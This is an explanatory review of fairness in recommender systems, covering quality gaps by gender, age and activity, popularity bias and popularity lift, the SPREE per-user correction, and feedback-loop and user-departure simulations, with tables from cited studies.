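Researchers used to report one average per dataset, so readers couldn't see whether some groups of real users got worse recommendations. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) broke the results down for two datasets and found that recommendation quality differed by gender and age. Larger groups sometimes got better recommendations, but not always, so group size could not fully explain the differences.

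*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou et al., 2021) repeated the test on 358,868 users of Last.fm and 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. Recommendation quality was lower for women than for men and fell with age. It was higher for people from countries with more users in the data, but showed no such trend with national income.

The country results fit the capacity explanation well. If recommendation quality depends on how much data a model has about similar users, a rich country with few users should have no advantage. The gender result fits too, because women are a minority on both services. *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) reports that women make up about 28% of the MovieLens users and 31% of those in a similar Last.fm dataset. The decline with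 age is harder to explain by group size alone, because the youngest users are also a small group.

Some of these patterns had exceptions on two measures other than NDCG, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and rank-biased precision (RBP). MRR depends only on the position of the first wanted item, scoring 1 if it is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. A group whose lists have one good film at the top and nothing else worth watching therefore scores as well as a group whose lists are good throughout. RBP is based on a reader who moves from each item to the next with a fixed probability. Unlike NDCG, it does not divide by the best score possible for that user, so people with more hidden items can reach higher scores. Because of these differences, a gap can show up on one measure and not on another.

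Neophytou and colleagues also tried to separate the possible causes, and found that users' activity and the popularity of the items they consumed predicted the quality of their recommendations better than their demographics did. One could conclude that recommenders work less well for users who supply little data or have unusual tastes, rather than for women or older people as such.

Differences in activity may not fully explain why some groget worse recommendations, because poor recommendations may themselves lower activity. Two new users might be equally enthusiastic about films, but one gets good recommendations and watches fifty films in a year, while the other gets bad ones and watches ten. An analyst would later find that activity predicts recommendation quality very well, and adjusting for activity would shrink or remove the gap between the two users. But the poor recommendations caused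 the low activity, so the adjustment removes part of the effect it was supposed to explain. Data from a single period cannot show which came first. Even if women's shorter average histories fully explained why they get worse recommendations, the service would still be worse for them.

### Children and older adults in newer tests

Two studies from 2025 tested whether children, as a small group with distinct tastes, get worse recommendations than adults. The larger one, *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025), used data from 5,949 film users, 10,325 music users and 6,950 book users. The researchers compared children (under 18 for films and books, 12 to 16 for music) with the age group that dominated each dataset (18 to 49 for films and books, 17 to 29 for music) and with everyone older. The table gives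 average NDCG for a matrix factorisation model. The last column shows results when the model was trained only on children's data.

| Data | Children | Dominant age group | Older adults | Children, trained on children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.302 | 0.197 |
| Music | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Books | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.034 |

Only the film results match the prediction that the dominant group does best. Children got the best music recommendations, and Ungruh and colleagues had earlier found the same among 18,065 Last.fm users (0.027 for children, 0.019 for the dominant group and 0.017 for adults of 30 and over). This is probably because children in these datasets listen to more popular songs, which recommenders tend to favour. Greater variety in their listening can't explain it, since they played fewer different songs over a year than the dominant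 group. On books, the difference between children and the dominant group was not statistically significant.

Older adults scored below the dominant group in all three datasets, although the difference was not significant for music. This agrees with the 2021 finding that quality falls with age. But another measure reverses the order for books. Older readers' recommendations matched the genres in their own histories most closely (a mismatch of 0.096, where lower is better), and children's matched least closely (0.160). Neither study compared men and women.

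In the training experiment, a model trained only on children served them worse than one trained on everyone. This held on all three datasets, and on books the score fell by two thirds. The result is evidence against the simple capacity explanation, in which adults' data crowds out children's tastes. Apparently a model learns a good deal about what a child likes from adults who like the same things. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because removing the adults also removes most of the data and leaves only 218 children for films and 266 for books. In the earlier Last.fm study, which had 1,215 children, the matrix factorisation model scored 0.027 with or without the adults, but a method that follows chains of shared listening from song to song fell from 0.015 to 0.003 without them.

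The result was different for a bestseller list, which recommends the same items to everyone. Building the list from children's choices alone raised their NDCG from 0.129 to 0.152 on films, and from 0.006 to 0.011 in the earlier music study, where only 46% of the 50 most popular songs overall were also in the children's top 50. As the example with 100 viewers would suggest, excluding the majority's data helps a minority when everyone shares one list, but a model that can distinguish between people can usually make good use of that data.

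These results come from few children and old data, and the music tests used listening records from 2009 and 2013. Data is even scarcer outside entertainment. In the job-application data from *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, sorting the test users by degree, experience and subject produces 36 groups, the largest with 70 people and the smallest with one.

### Language models and live services

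Language models can also favour popular items, even though they have far more capacity than models with a few dozen factors. Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to recommend young-adult books published in 2015, using records from the reading site Goodreads. It mostly recommended popular books and authors, even to readers who preferred niche ones.

The researchers then altered the training data and trained the same model again. They picked 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, and added one of ten niche books and up to seven older books by niche authors to each reader's record. Recommendations for the readers who liked those niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The model therefore had enough capacity to learn their tastes, but the original data provided too little training signal for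 them. It is hard to tell from published work whether much larger models behave the same way. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that studies of language-model recommenders differ so much in their tasks, data and measures that comparing their results directly can mislead.

The advantage of active users is the most widely supported part of the pattern. *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis) reports that people with rich histories often get more accurate recommendations than people with short ones. Some of this advantage may come from the way accuracy is tested. In the children's film data, even random recommendations scored higher for viewers aged 18 to 49 (0.013) than for older viewers (0.010), because the younger adults had rated more films and a random list was therefore more likely to include a film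 they had rated.

*From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, rather than a test using hidden items in an old log. Its method aims to help people discover new kinds of product by going back to products the system scored highly for them in the past 30 days but never displayed. The share of such discoveries rose by 8.91 percentage points for the most active users, 1.51 for the next group and 0.47 for the one after that. For the least active users it changed by −0.03 points, effectively nothing, because they use the service too little to build up a stock of undisplayed products. The update therefore left no group noticeably worse off but widened the difference between heavy and light users.

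The paper argues that light users care less about discovery and that other parts of the system serve them. That may be true. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a study of a working news app, found that the least active readers clicked on the most popular articles, apparently because they mainly came to catch up on trending news. Someone who opens an app twice a week for the headlines may be happy with a list that would bore a daily reader. A short history can reflect either modest needs or poor service, and a company would have to ask its light users or run an experiment to find out which.

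Outsiders have even less information, but they can audit a live service with sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate a kind of user. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used them to study YouTube in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan. Each account watched ten videos typical of a Kyrgyz-speaking or Russian-speaking child or adult, and then followed the recommendations. The researchers also simulated a parent and child sharing a device, which mixes two people's tastes in one profile. Such an audit can show which languages a service recommends to each kind of user, but not whether Kyrgyz-speaking children get less enjoyable videos than Russian-speaking children, because it collects no reactions from real viewers.

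## Popular items and users with unusual tastes

Some users are in a minority because of their tastes rather than their age, gender or country. Recommenders tend to offer them popular items. Recommending popular items more than users' tastes warrant is called popularity bias. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Chinese review site Douban, where the most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of recorded interactions but over 99.7% of the places in a matrix factorisation model's recommendations. The top 0.6% of items alone took more than 63% of the places.

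### Why hits are the safer guess

Suppose a film service has 20 hits and 2,000 lesser-known films. Nine of the next ten films Joe will watch are hits, but only three of Ann's next ten are. If the service has only these proportions to work with, each hit has a 45% chance of being among Joe's ten films (9 out of 20) and a 15% chance of being among Ann's (3 out of 20). Each lesser-known film has only a 0.35% chance of being among Ann's (7 out of 2,000). The safest list of ten films for either of them is therefore all hits. On average, Joe will want 4.5 of the films on it and Ann will want 1.5. Ann gets no lesser-known films, although they make up 70% of what she watches.

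To do better for Ann, the service has to distinguish her seven lesser-known films from the other 1,993. If it could narrow the field to 46 films that included all seven, each would have a 15.2% chance of being one of hers, slightly higher than the chance for a hit. But narrowing the field takes data, and lesser-known films have the least. So a recommender can fill Ann's list with hits just by making the most accurate guess it can for each place.

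The way models learn adds to this. Lin and colleagues split a trained model's predicted scores for every user and item into factors, from strongest to weakest. The strongest factor almost exactly matched the items' popularity. For three kinds of model on three datasets, the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.98, where 1 means they are proportional. In effect, the model first learns which items are popular, then uses weaker factors to adjust for individual taste.

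A model with fewer numbers per user can represent fewer of the adjustments, so the bestseller factor dominates. Using film data from MovieLens, Lin and colleagues found that smaller models recommended more popular items. Training time also mattered, because the strongest factor grew quickly while many of the others were still growing when training ended. The preference for popular films was therefore worst early on and then declined. Training for much longer would reduce it further, but that takes more computing time and the model may start to fit noise.

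*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) traces the effect to individual training steps. For each recorded viewing of a film, training moves the film's numbers a little towards the viewer's numbers. If almost everyone has watched the film, these small moves add up to a push towards the average user, proportional to the film's popularity. The film then gets a fairly high score for almost everybody, including people like Ann.

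### Popularity lift

Research on popularity bias used to concentrate on the items that recommenders neglected. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, looked at the users instead. They compared the popularity of the films people had rated with the popularity of the films they were recommended. Researchers now call the relative rise popularity lift:

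popularity lift = (average popularity of list − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

An item's popularity here is the share of all users who have rated it. Suppose the films in Joe's history average 40% popularity, and those on his list average 48%. His lift is (0.48 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 0.2. If Ann's history averages 10% and her list 30%, her lift is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 2. A lift of zero means the list is as popular as the history, and a negative lift means it is less popular. For a group, the formula uses the average over its members.

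Because the formula divides by the popularity of the history, it produces large numbers for people with niche tastes. If Joe and Ann both got the same bestseller list, with an average popularity of 48%, his lift would still be 0.2 and hers would be 3.8. The difference correctly shows that the list is much further from her habits than from his, but it doesn't measure how much worse off she is, since her lift would be 3.8 even if she enjoyed every film.

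Abdollahpouri and colleagues used a million ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users and counted the most-rated 20% of films as popular. They defined niche users as the fifth of users whose ratings included the smallest share of popular films. More than half of the films this group had rated were outside the popular 20%. Blockbuster-focused users were the fifth with the largest share of popular films, which averaged over 85%. They then tuned four recommenders to similar overall precision and had each recommend ten films per user.

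In every user group, all four algorithms recommended a larger share of popular films than users had in their histories. Niche users had the highest popularity lift with each algorithm, and almost all of their recommendations were popular films. SVD++, an extended form of matrix factorisation, matched users' histories most closely, so part of the problem depends on the choice of algorithm.

Niche users had also rated more films than the other groups, partly because anyone who rates hundreds of films will run out of popular ones. The usual advantage of active users did not protect them from popularity bias, even though they supplied a large share of the data behind everyone's recommendations. Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation*, found the same with books. Most of the nine algorithms they tested failed to match the tastes of readers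 with niche or mixed interests, despite those readers' longer histories.

The 2019 study compared the popularity of the films and did not report accuracy for each group, so it does not show whether niche users were less satisfied with their recommendations.

### Films, anime and music

*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) also reports accuracy. Kowald used 3,000 users from each of Last.fm (music), MovieLens (films) and MyAnimeList (anime), and divided each service's users into three groups of 1,000 by their interest in popular items. The table gives his results for a matrix factorisation model. Error is the average difference between predicted and actual ratings, on a scale of 1 to 1,000 for music, 1 to 5 for films and 1 to 10 for anime. Miscalibration is the genre mismatch (Kullback-Leibler divergence) described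 earlier. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Data | Interest in popular items | Error | Miscalibration | Popularity lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Low | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Films | Medium | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Films | High | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Anime | Low | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Anime | Medium | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Anime | High | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Music | Low | 42.47 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
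| Music | Medium | 34.03 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Music | High | 41.14 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The group with the least interest in popular items had the highest error and the worst miscalibration in all three datasets. The same was true with a second recommender, which looks for users with similar histories. All these differences were statistically significant, but some were small. For films, the error was 0.75 stars for the low-interest group and 0.70 for the high-interest group, a difference few people would notice. Rating error is also an indirect measure, since a model with a higher error can still produce better lists, as in the example with 100 viewers.

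The differences in genre are easier to see as a loss to the user. For anime, miscalibration was 0.91 for the low-interest group and 0.63 for the high-interest group. Abdollahpouri and colleagues had suggested that popularity and genre might be linked because some genres are more popular than others, so a recommender that favours popular items will also favour those genres. They explored this link further in *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019), using data from MovieLens and Yahoo Movies.

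Popularity lift followed the same pattern for films and anime but not for music. On Last.fm, listeners with little interest in popular artists had the lowest lift, 0.10, compared with 0.33 for those with the most interest. The second recommender also gave the low-interest listeners the lowest lift, 0.52, compared with about 0.8 for the other two groups.

Kowald blames the popularity lift measure, which counts each artist once, however often someone listens. This matters because people usually watch a film once but play the same music repeatedly. Suppose a listener has played one star 500 times and nine obscure artists once each. Popularity lift treats this history as 90% obscure, although the star accounts for 98% of the plays. Recommending other stars would then produce a high lift even if they suited the listener well. Kowald proposes weighting artists by the number of plays but has not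 yet tested this, so his explanation is plausible but not established. The errors also follow a less regular pattern for music than for films. They were almost as large for mainstream listeners as for niche listeners, and much smaller for those in between.

Niche users may have little in common except that they avoid hits, so averages for them can hide large differences. Kowald's *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) separates several kinds of listener outside the mainstream. Fans of ambient music got more accurate recommendations on average than mainstream listeners, while fans of hard music got the least accurate of all. One possible reason is that listeners in some niches have similar tastes, so one fan's history is a good guide to another's. The same work also compares popularity bias by gender, and all but one of the personalised algorithms it tested increased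 the bias for women.

It is unclear how far these results apply outside entertainment. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) questions whether commonly used datasets represent real problems of popularity bias. It also notes that job recommendation, healthcare and banking, where unfairness could do serious harm, still lack suitable data.

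### Evidence from live services

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and found that users with niche tastes were more likely to leave. They classed users as niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with less popular items, and popular-heavy if at least 70% were with popular ones. They counted users as having left after 30 days in a row without activity. Close to half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with about a quarter of the popular-heavy users. Users who left had also tended to click on items further down their lists, which is consistent with their best matches not being at the top. But this was not an experiment, and niche-heavy users may have left for other reasons, such as a catalogue that lacked the music they wanted.

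In a field experiment at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, personalisation made reading less concentrated on popular articles, which seems at first to contradict the studies of old data. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* describes the test, which ran for 34 days in and around December 2023 with about 58,000 subscribers using the mobile version. Editors chose some of the front-page articles, and a formula ranked the rest. For the control group, the formula gave a weight of 50% to popularity, 25% to recency and 25% to how often readers had clicked on the article when they saw it. For the other group, these weights fell to 40%, 20% and 20%, and the remaining 20% went to a personal score from a matrix factorisation model.

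The most popular fifth of articles received 87.6% of the average reader's clicks in the control group and 84.0% in the personalised group. Readers in the personalised group saw the average article 16% fewer times. Most of this fall came from readers scrolling less, and so seeing about 12% fewer articles in total, rather than from a change in what the system recommended. On an average day, the personalised group as a whole saw 245 different articles and the control group saw 142, which is a clearer sign of variety.

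The studies of old data by Abdollahpouri and colleagues and by Kowald compared personalised lists with people's own histories and found the recommended items too popular. The Aftenposten experiment compared personalised lists with a ranking that was the same for everyone and half based on popularity. Personalised lists can contain less popular items than a bestseller list and still be too popular for Ann. Part of the effect at Aftenposten may have come from reducing the weight on popularity from 50% to 40% rather than from personalisation, since the test did not examine the two changes separately.

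The newspaper also divided readers into three groups by how many articles they clicked on. The table shows the share of displayed articles that readers clicked on and the number of articles each reader saw per day.

| Reader activity | Click rate, control | Click rate, personalised | Articles seen, control | Articles seen, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.611 | 0.672 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
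| Medium | 0.527 | 0.594 | 2.78 | 2.56 |
| High | 0.449 | 0.544 | 5.52 | 4.48 |

Click rates rose in every group, by 10% for the least active readers, 13% for the middle group and 21% for the most active. The share of clicks on popular articles fell by a similar proportion in all three, roughly 4% to 5%. Personalisation therefore seems to have helped occasional readers too, though less than frequent ones.

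Most of the improvement came from less scrolling. Across all readers, clicks per person rose by only 1.2%, so people mainly found about as many articles with less effort. The researchers grouped readers by their clicks during the test itself, which personalisation could have influenced, so the readers in a given row may not be strictly comparable. The groups also reflect activity rather than taste. Because the study did not compare readers with mainstream and unusual interests, it cannot show whether those with unusual interests benefited most.

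A much larger experiment at Netflix tested whether better personalisation reduces reliance on hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups drawn from about 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix made during the test. None of the improvements aimed to promote less popular titles.

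The improved system moved recommendations away from the most-watched 5% of titles. Nearly all of that share went to the next 45% rather than to the bottom half of the catalogue. A standard concentration index, the sum of all titles' squared shares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing time rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%, so subscribers apparently wanted at least some of the titles that replaced the hits.

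Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender tries to identify each person's favourite title and recommends a popular one when it can't. Improvements help moderately popular titles most, because these have enough data for a better algorithm to use and enough potential viewers to matter. The least popular titles still have too little data. If this is right, people who like moderately obscure films will gain from better algorithms well before people who like very obscure ones. However, the experiment reports results by title, not by viewers' tastes.

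### SPREE and a correction for each user

Lowering the scores of popular items for everyone would take them away from people who want them. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) instead propose SPREE, a method that adjusts each user's recommendations separately. It works on an already trained transformer, so engineers do not need to retrain the recommender.

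Popularity lift compares only averages, so the researchers first needed a better measure. Suppose half the films in someone's history are hits and half are very obscure. A list of moderately popular films could have the same average, and therefore a lift of zero, without including any hits or very obscure films. Their popularity calibration error compares the whole spread of popularity instead.

To calculate it for Ann, take the popularity level that 20% of her recommended films fall below. If her list matched her history, 20% of the films in her history would fall below that level too. Suppose that the actual share is 60%, and that at the levels for 40%, 60% and 80% of the list, the shares of her history are 80%, 90% and 100%. The error is the average squared difference:

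(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.11

In general, with *m* levels τⱼ and the matching shares of the history hⱼ, the formula is

PCE = (1/*m*) · Σ (τⱼ − hⱼ)²

A perfect match scores 0. Squaring removes the direction of the mismatch, so the researchers also plot the shares on a curve. Ann's shares are all higher than the levels, so her list is too popular. If they were lower, it would be too obscure.

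The researchers next looked for where the transformer represents popularity. They created 5,000 artificial users whose viewing histories were random selections from the most popular 10% of items, and another 5,000 with histories from the least popular 10%. They averaged the transformer's activations (the lists of numbers it produces as it processes a history) for each set, subtracted the popular average from the obscure one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction **v** that points from popular towards obscure. They did this at many points in the network and chose the one where a simple classifier could best tell the two sets apart, which was usually the last position in the last layer.

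Pushing everyone's activations along **v** would make everyone's recommendations more obscure. SPREE instead estimates how far, and in which direction, each user's list is off. It starts from the median popularity of the list and asks what share of the user's history is less popular than that. Subtracting 0.5 gives the user's bias. If the share for Ann is 85%, her bias is 0.35. If the share is 30% for a fan of blockbusters, that person's bias is −0.2, because the list is too obscure. The researchers train a small regression model *f* to predict this number from the activations **x**, and then adjust them:

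**x**′ = **x** + λ · *f*(**x**) · **v**

The number λ sets the overall strength of the adjustment. With λ = 8 and accurate predictions, Ann's activations move 2.8 units towards obscure items, and the blockbuster fan's move 1.6 units towards popular ones. Activations don't move for a user whose list already matches. In practice, the predictions explained 64% of the variation in bias between users on the largest dataset, but only about a fifth on two of the others.

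Schirmer and colleagues tested SPREE on visits to places in Tokyo recorded in the app Foursquare, two sets of MovieLens ratings, and reviews from the site RateBeer. The table gives the average popularity calibration error for lists of 100 items, at the strongest setting that reduced NDCG by no more than 10%.

| Data | Original recommendations | Error before | Error with SPREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare | Well matched | 0.210 | 0.200 |
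| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | Too obscure | 0.211 | 0.176 |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | Too obscure | 0.418 | 0.382 |
| RateBeer | Too obscure | 0.321 | 0.293 |

The mismatch fell by between 4% and 16%, so most of it remained. There was generally little loss of accuracy. NDCG hardly changed on Foursquare and the smaller MovieLens set, and rose slightly on RateBeer. A competing method that favours items the user has chosen before also reduced the mismatch, but it lowered accuracy on every dataset except Foursquare, where people often return to the same places.

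On three of the four datasets, the original model recommended items that were less popular than users preferred, the opposite of the usual complaint. The median recommended item was more popular than only about 45% of the items in a typical user's history, where a perfect match would give 50%. Abdollahpouri and colleagues had found recommendations far too popular on the same smaller MovieLens dataset. They used older algorithms and lists of ten films rather than 100, which may explain part of the difference, since a longer list has to include more than the biggest hits. Each service therefore needs to check its own system for popularity bias, because assuming it has the problem can make matters worse.

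Removing the personal estimate from SPREE, so that it pushed all users equally towards obscure items, raised the error from 0.210 to 0.509 on Foursquare and from 0.211 to 0.434 on the smaller MovieLens set. The error also rose on RateBeer. On the larger MovieLens set it fell slightly, to 0.378, which is surprising because the recommendations there were already too obscure on average. The full version of SPREE barely changed the overall popularity of the recommended items. It mostly gave more popular items to some users and less popular ones to others.

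Schirmer and colleagues report only averages over all users, so their results don't show whether users with niche tastes benefited. Recommendations could lean towards obscure items on average while Ann still got too many hits, and the average improvement could come entirely from people who wanted more hits. Schirmer and colleagues' measure gives each user a separate score, so they could have compared niche and mainstream users without running another experiment.

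## How repeated retraining changes the gap between groups

Most of the tests described so far train a recommender once on an existing log and then score it. A live service retrains its model repeatedly, on data that its own recommendations helped to produce. A quality gap can therefore grow, shrink or disappear from the measurements even if no one changes the algorithm.

Repeated retraining can change the gap between groups through two feedback loops. In the profile loop, people accept some of what a service recommends, and the service adds each acceptance to their preference profile as evidence of their taste. In the retention loop, people who get poor recommendations stop using the service, so the next version of the model has less data on people like them. Retention is the share of users who keep using a service from one period to the next. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De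 Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) makes a similar distinction between an individual loop and a sampling loop. Most of the evidence on both loops comes from simulations and mathematical models, because outsiders cannot watch a company retrain its system for years. The results depend heavily on how the simulated users behave.

### Accepted recommendations enter the profile

Suppose Ann has watched 70 musicals and 30 war films. For the next 20 weeks the service shows her only war films, and she watches one a week because she wants to watch something. Her profile now holds 70 musicals and 50 war films, so the recorded share of musicals has fallen from 70% to 58%. She likes musicals as much as ever, but a calibrated recommender would now aim for 58% musicals.

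Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated this process with a million MovieLens ratings, about three quarters of them from 4,331 men and the rest from 1,709 women. They ran three algorithms for 20 rounds each: a search for users with similar tastes, a form of matrix factorisation that learns to rank films, and a list of the most popular films the user had not yet rated. In each round they trained the algorithm, recommended films to everyone, and randomly drew the film each user accepted, favouring films near the top of the list. They then generated a rating from the user's and the film's average ratings plus some noise, and added it to the user's profile.

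The researchers tracked recorded tastes by calculating the share of each of 18 genres in the profiles and measuring the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With all three algorithms, women's profiles moved further from their starting point than men's. The women's combined genre mix also moved towards the whole population's initial mix, which men's ratings dominated. The men's mix moved slightly away from it, but the distance between the two groups still shrank sharply.

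Mansoury and colleagues note that only the record of users' tastes changed in their simulation. It could not have shown a change in real tastes, because its users choose films by their position on the list. A simulated woman who hates war films accepts one at the top as readily as someone who loves them. Real users would refuse some of these films, so the drift on a real service is probably slower.

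Part of the difference between men and women may also come from profile length. The women had rated 144 films on average and the men 174. If each round adds one film, 20 rounds add about 14% to the average woman's profile and 11% to the average man's, so identical recommendations would shift the women's profiles more. The simulation does not separate this from the effect of being outnumbered.

This kind of drift can also hide a quality gap, because a recommender scores higher in tests on logged data when it offers more of what it has already shown. Mansoury and colleagues found that the data on women got worse, but they did not compare recommendation quality for men and women, so a wider gap in real satisfaction is only a reasonable guess.

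The simulated recommendations also became more popular from round to round. If films in the log have an average popularity of *P*, recommended films average *P* + *θ*, and users add *K* accepted recommendations to a log of *D* ratings, the new average is roughly

*P* + *θK* / (*D* + *K*)

If the log holds a million ratings, each round adds 6,040 more, and recommendations are 20 percentage points more popular than the log, the log's average popularity rises by 0.12 points in one round. This rise is slow, but the next model is trained on the more popular log. The argument holds only if *θ* is positive. Where recommendations are too obscure to begin with, as on most of Schirmer and colleagues' datasets, the same formula predicts a drift towards obscure items.

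Real tastes might shift as well. De Pasquale and colleagues model this with a user whose interest *x* in a topic lies between 0 and 1 and moves towards whatever the service shows:

*x*(next) = (1 − *α*) · *x* + *α* · *r*

Here *α* is the strength of the influence. The service sets *r* to 1 for anyone whose interest exceeds 0.5 and to 0 for everyone else. With *α* at 0.1, two people who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations, so two groups that differ slightly at first move towards opposite extremes. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the recommendations with random content, interests stayed between the extremes, but engagement fell as the share of random content rose. The model assumes that exposure changes interest, which only field experiments can establish.

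### Whether people become more alike

Mansoury and colleagues' simulated users have no tastes beyond what their logs record, so the simulation can't show whether the drift harms them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) avoids this problem by giving 100 simulated users fixed tastes. Each item has a true value to each user, and users know nearly all of that value before choosing. They weigh what they know against the item's position on the list, so they can pass over a poor recommendation near the top.

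The researchers compared several recommenders with an ideal one that knew the true values. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two users who each chose ten items, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33.

A recommender trained only once made similar users slightly more alike, but the effect faded. When retrained in every round, all the recommenders except a random one made users more alike than the ideal recommendations did. This excess similarity kept growing without giving users more value. Some convergence is harmless, because people with the same tastes should end up with many of the same items, but convergence beyond what their tastes justify is a problem.

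Users who got less value, relative to the ideal, generally had choices that had moved closer to those of their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a small set of learned factors represents these users' tastes badly, which would fit the capacity problem in average-loss training. They did not define user groups, though, and a correlation across simulated individuals cannot prove that convergence caused the loss. In a preliminary test, they reweighted the training data to correct for the influence of past recommendations. This raised value and reduced convergence, so retraining does not seem to make the harm inevitable.

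Two later simulations by one research group appear to give contradictory results about variety. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and retrained several algorithms monthly for 24 simulated months. They varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a purchase comes from the recommended list. Other purchases came from a mix of bestsellers, products the person regularly bought and random unfamiliar products.

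At the end of the two years, individuals' purchases were more varied at higher levels of adoption. The Gini index across a person's own products was between 11% and 35% lower at full adoption than at none, depending on the algorithm. But the shop's total sales generally became more concentrated on a few products. Both can happen together if, for example, ten people who each bought only their own favourite all add the same three bestsellers. Each person's purchases become more varied, while a larger share of total sales goes to those three products.

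Light buyers, the tenth of users with the fewest purchases, got almost none of the extra variety with the two algorithms the researchers examined. The gains went to medium and heavy buyers, much as on Taobao. Full adoption of LightGCN, which spreads information along chains of shared purchases, raised similarity between users by 110%, while NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation, lowered it by up to 33%. On this dataset, NeuMF was both the most accurate algorithm tested and the one that kept users most distinct.

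Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, ran a similar simulation on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, but also followed users from month to month. Individual variety fell over time in both datasets at every adoption rate. The paper therefore concludes that the apparent gain in the earlier kind of comparison was illusory.

That seems too strong. The adoption rates ran from 0 to 1, and at a rate of 0 nobody follows the recommendations. If variety falls at a similar pace there, much of the fall probably comes from the simulated users' built-in habits, since they draw 40% of the products they consider from what they already buy most. It is a better test of the recommender to compare people who follow recommendations with people who don't at the same point in time, and in that comparison the followers mostly had more varied histories. Greater variety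 also doesn't necessarily mean that people are discovering new things, since with one algorithm on Last.fm, people mainly spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

Researchers agree more that recommendations for the user base as a whole become concentrated on fewer items. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated 50 rounds on four datasets, with users picking at random from lists of 30, and found this with nearly all of their algorithms. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a correction designed for a single moment may fail over time, because the loop that produced the disparity keeps running. Holzleitner and colleagues tested whether corrections last by reapplying two corrections for popularity bias in every round. Both kept working throughout the simulation on the dense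 film data. However, the corrections needed high strength settings and had limited effect on sparse data, where each user has rated few of the available items. The study measured fairness to items and left user groups for later work.

### When badly served users leave

People may also stop using a service that gives them poor recommendations. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) analysed how such departures affect any model that a company keeps retraining on its current users, such as a speech recogniser or a text autocomplete system. They found that training to minimise average loss can make service unequal over time, even if the groups start out equally well served and the same size.

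Their simplest example has two groups, one at −1 and one at +1, and a service that must choose a single number *θ* for everybody. Suppose −1 stands for a catalogue of musicals and +1 for a catalogue of war films. Each person's loss is the squared distance between *θ* and what they want, so musical fans lose (*θ* + 1)² and war-film fans lose (*θ* − 1)². The share of people who stay for another round is exp(−loss), which is 100% at a loss of 0, about 37% at 1 and about 2% at 4.

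Average-loss training sets *θ* to the mean of what current users want. With 1,000 people in each group, the mean is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. About 368 people in each group stay. If 632 new users join each group, both groups return to 1,000 and equal service could in principle continue indefinitely.

Now suppose chance produces 1,100 war-film fans and 900 musical fans. The mean moves to 0.1, so the loss is 0.81 for war-film fans and 1.21 for musical fans. The table shows the two groups over successive rounds, still with 632 arrivals each per round.

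| Round | War-film fans | Musical fans | *θ* | War-film fans who stay | Musical fans who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,100 | 900 | 0.100 | 44% | 30% |
| 1 | 1,121 | 900 | 0.109 | 45% | 29% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 895 | 0.120 | 46% | 29% |
| 10 | 1,364 | 813 | 0.253 | 57% | 21% |

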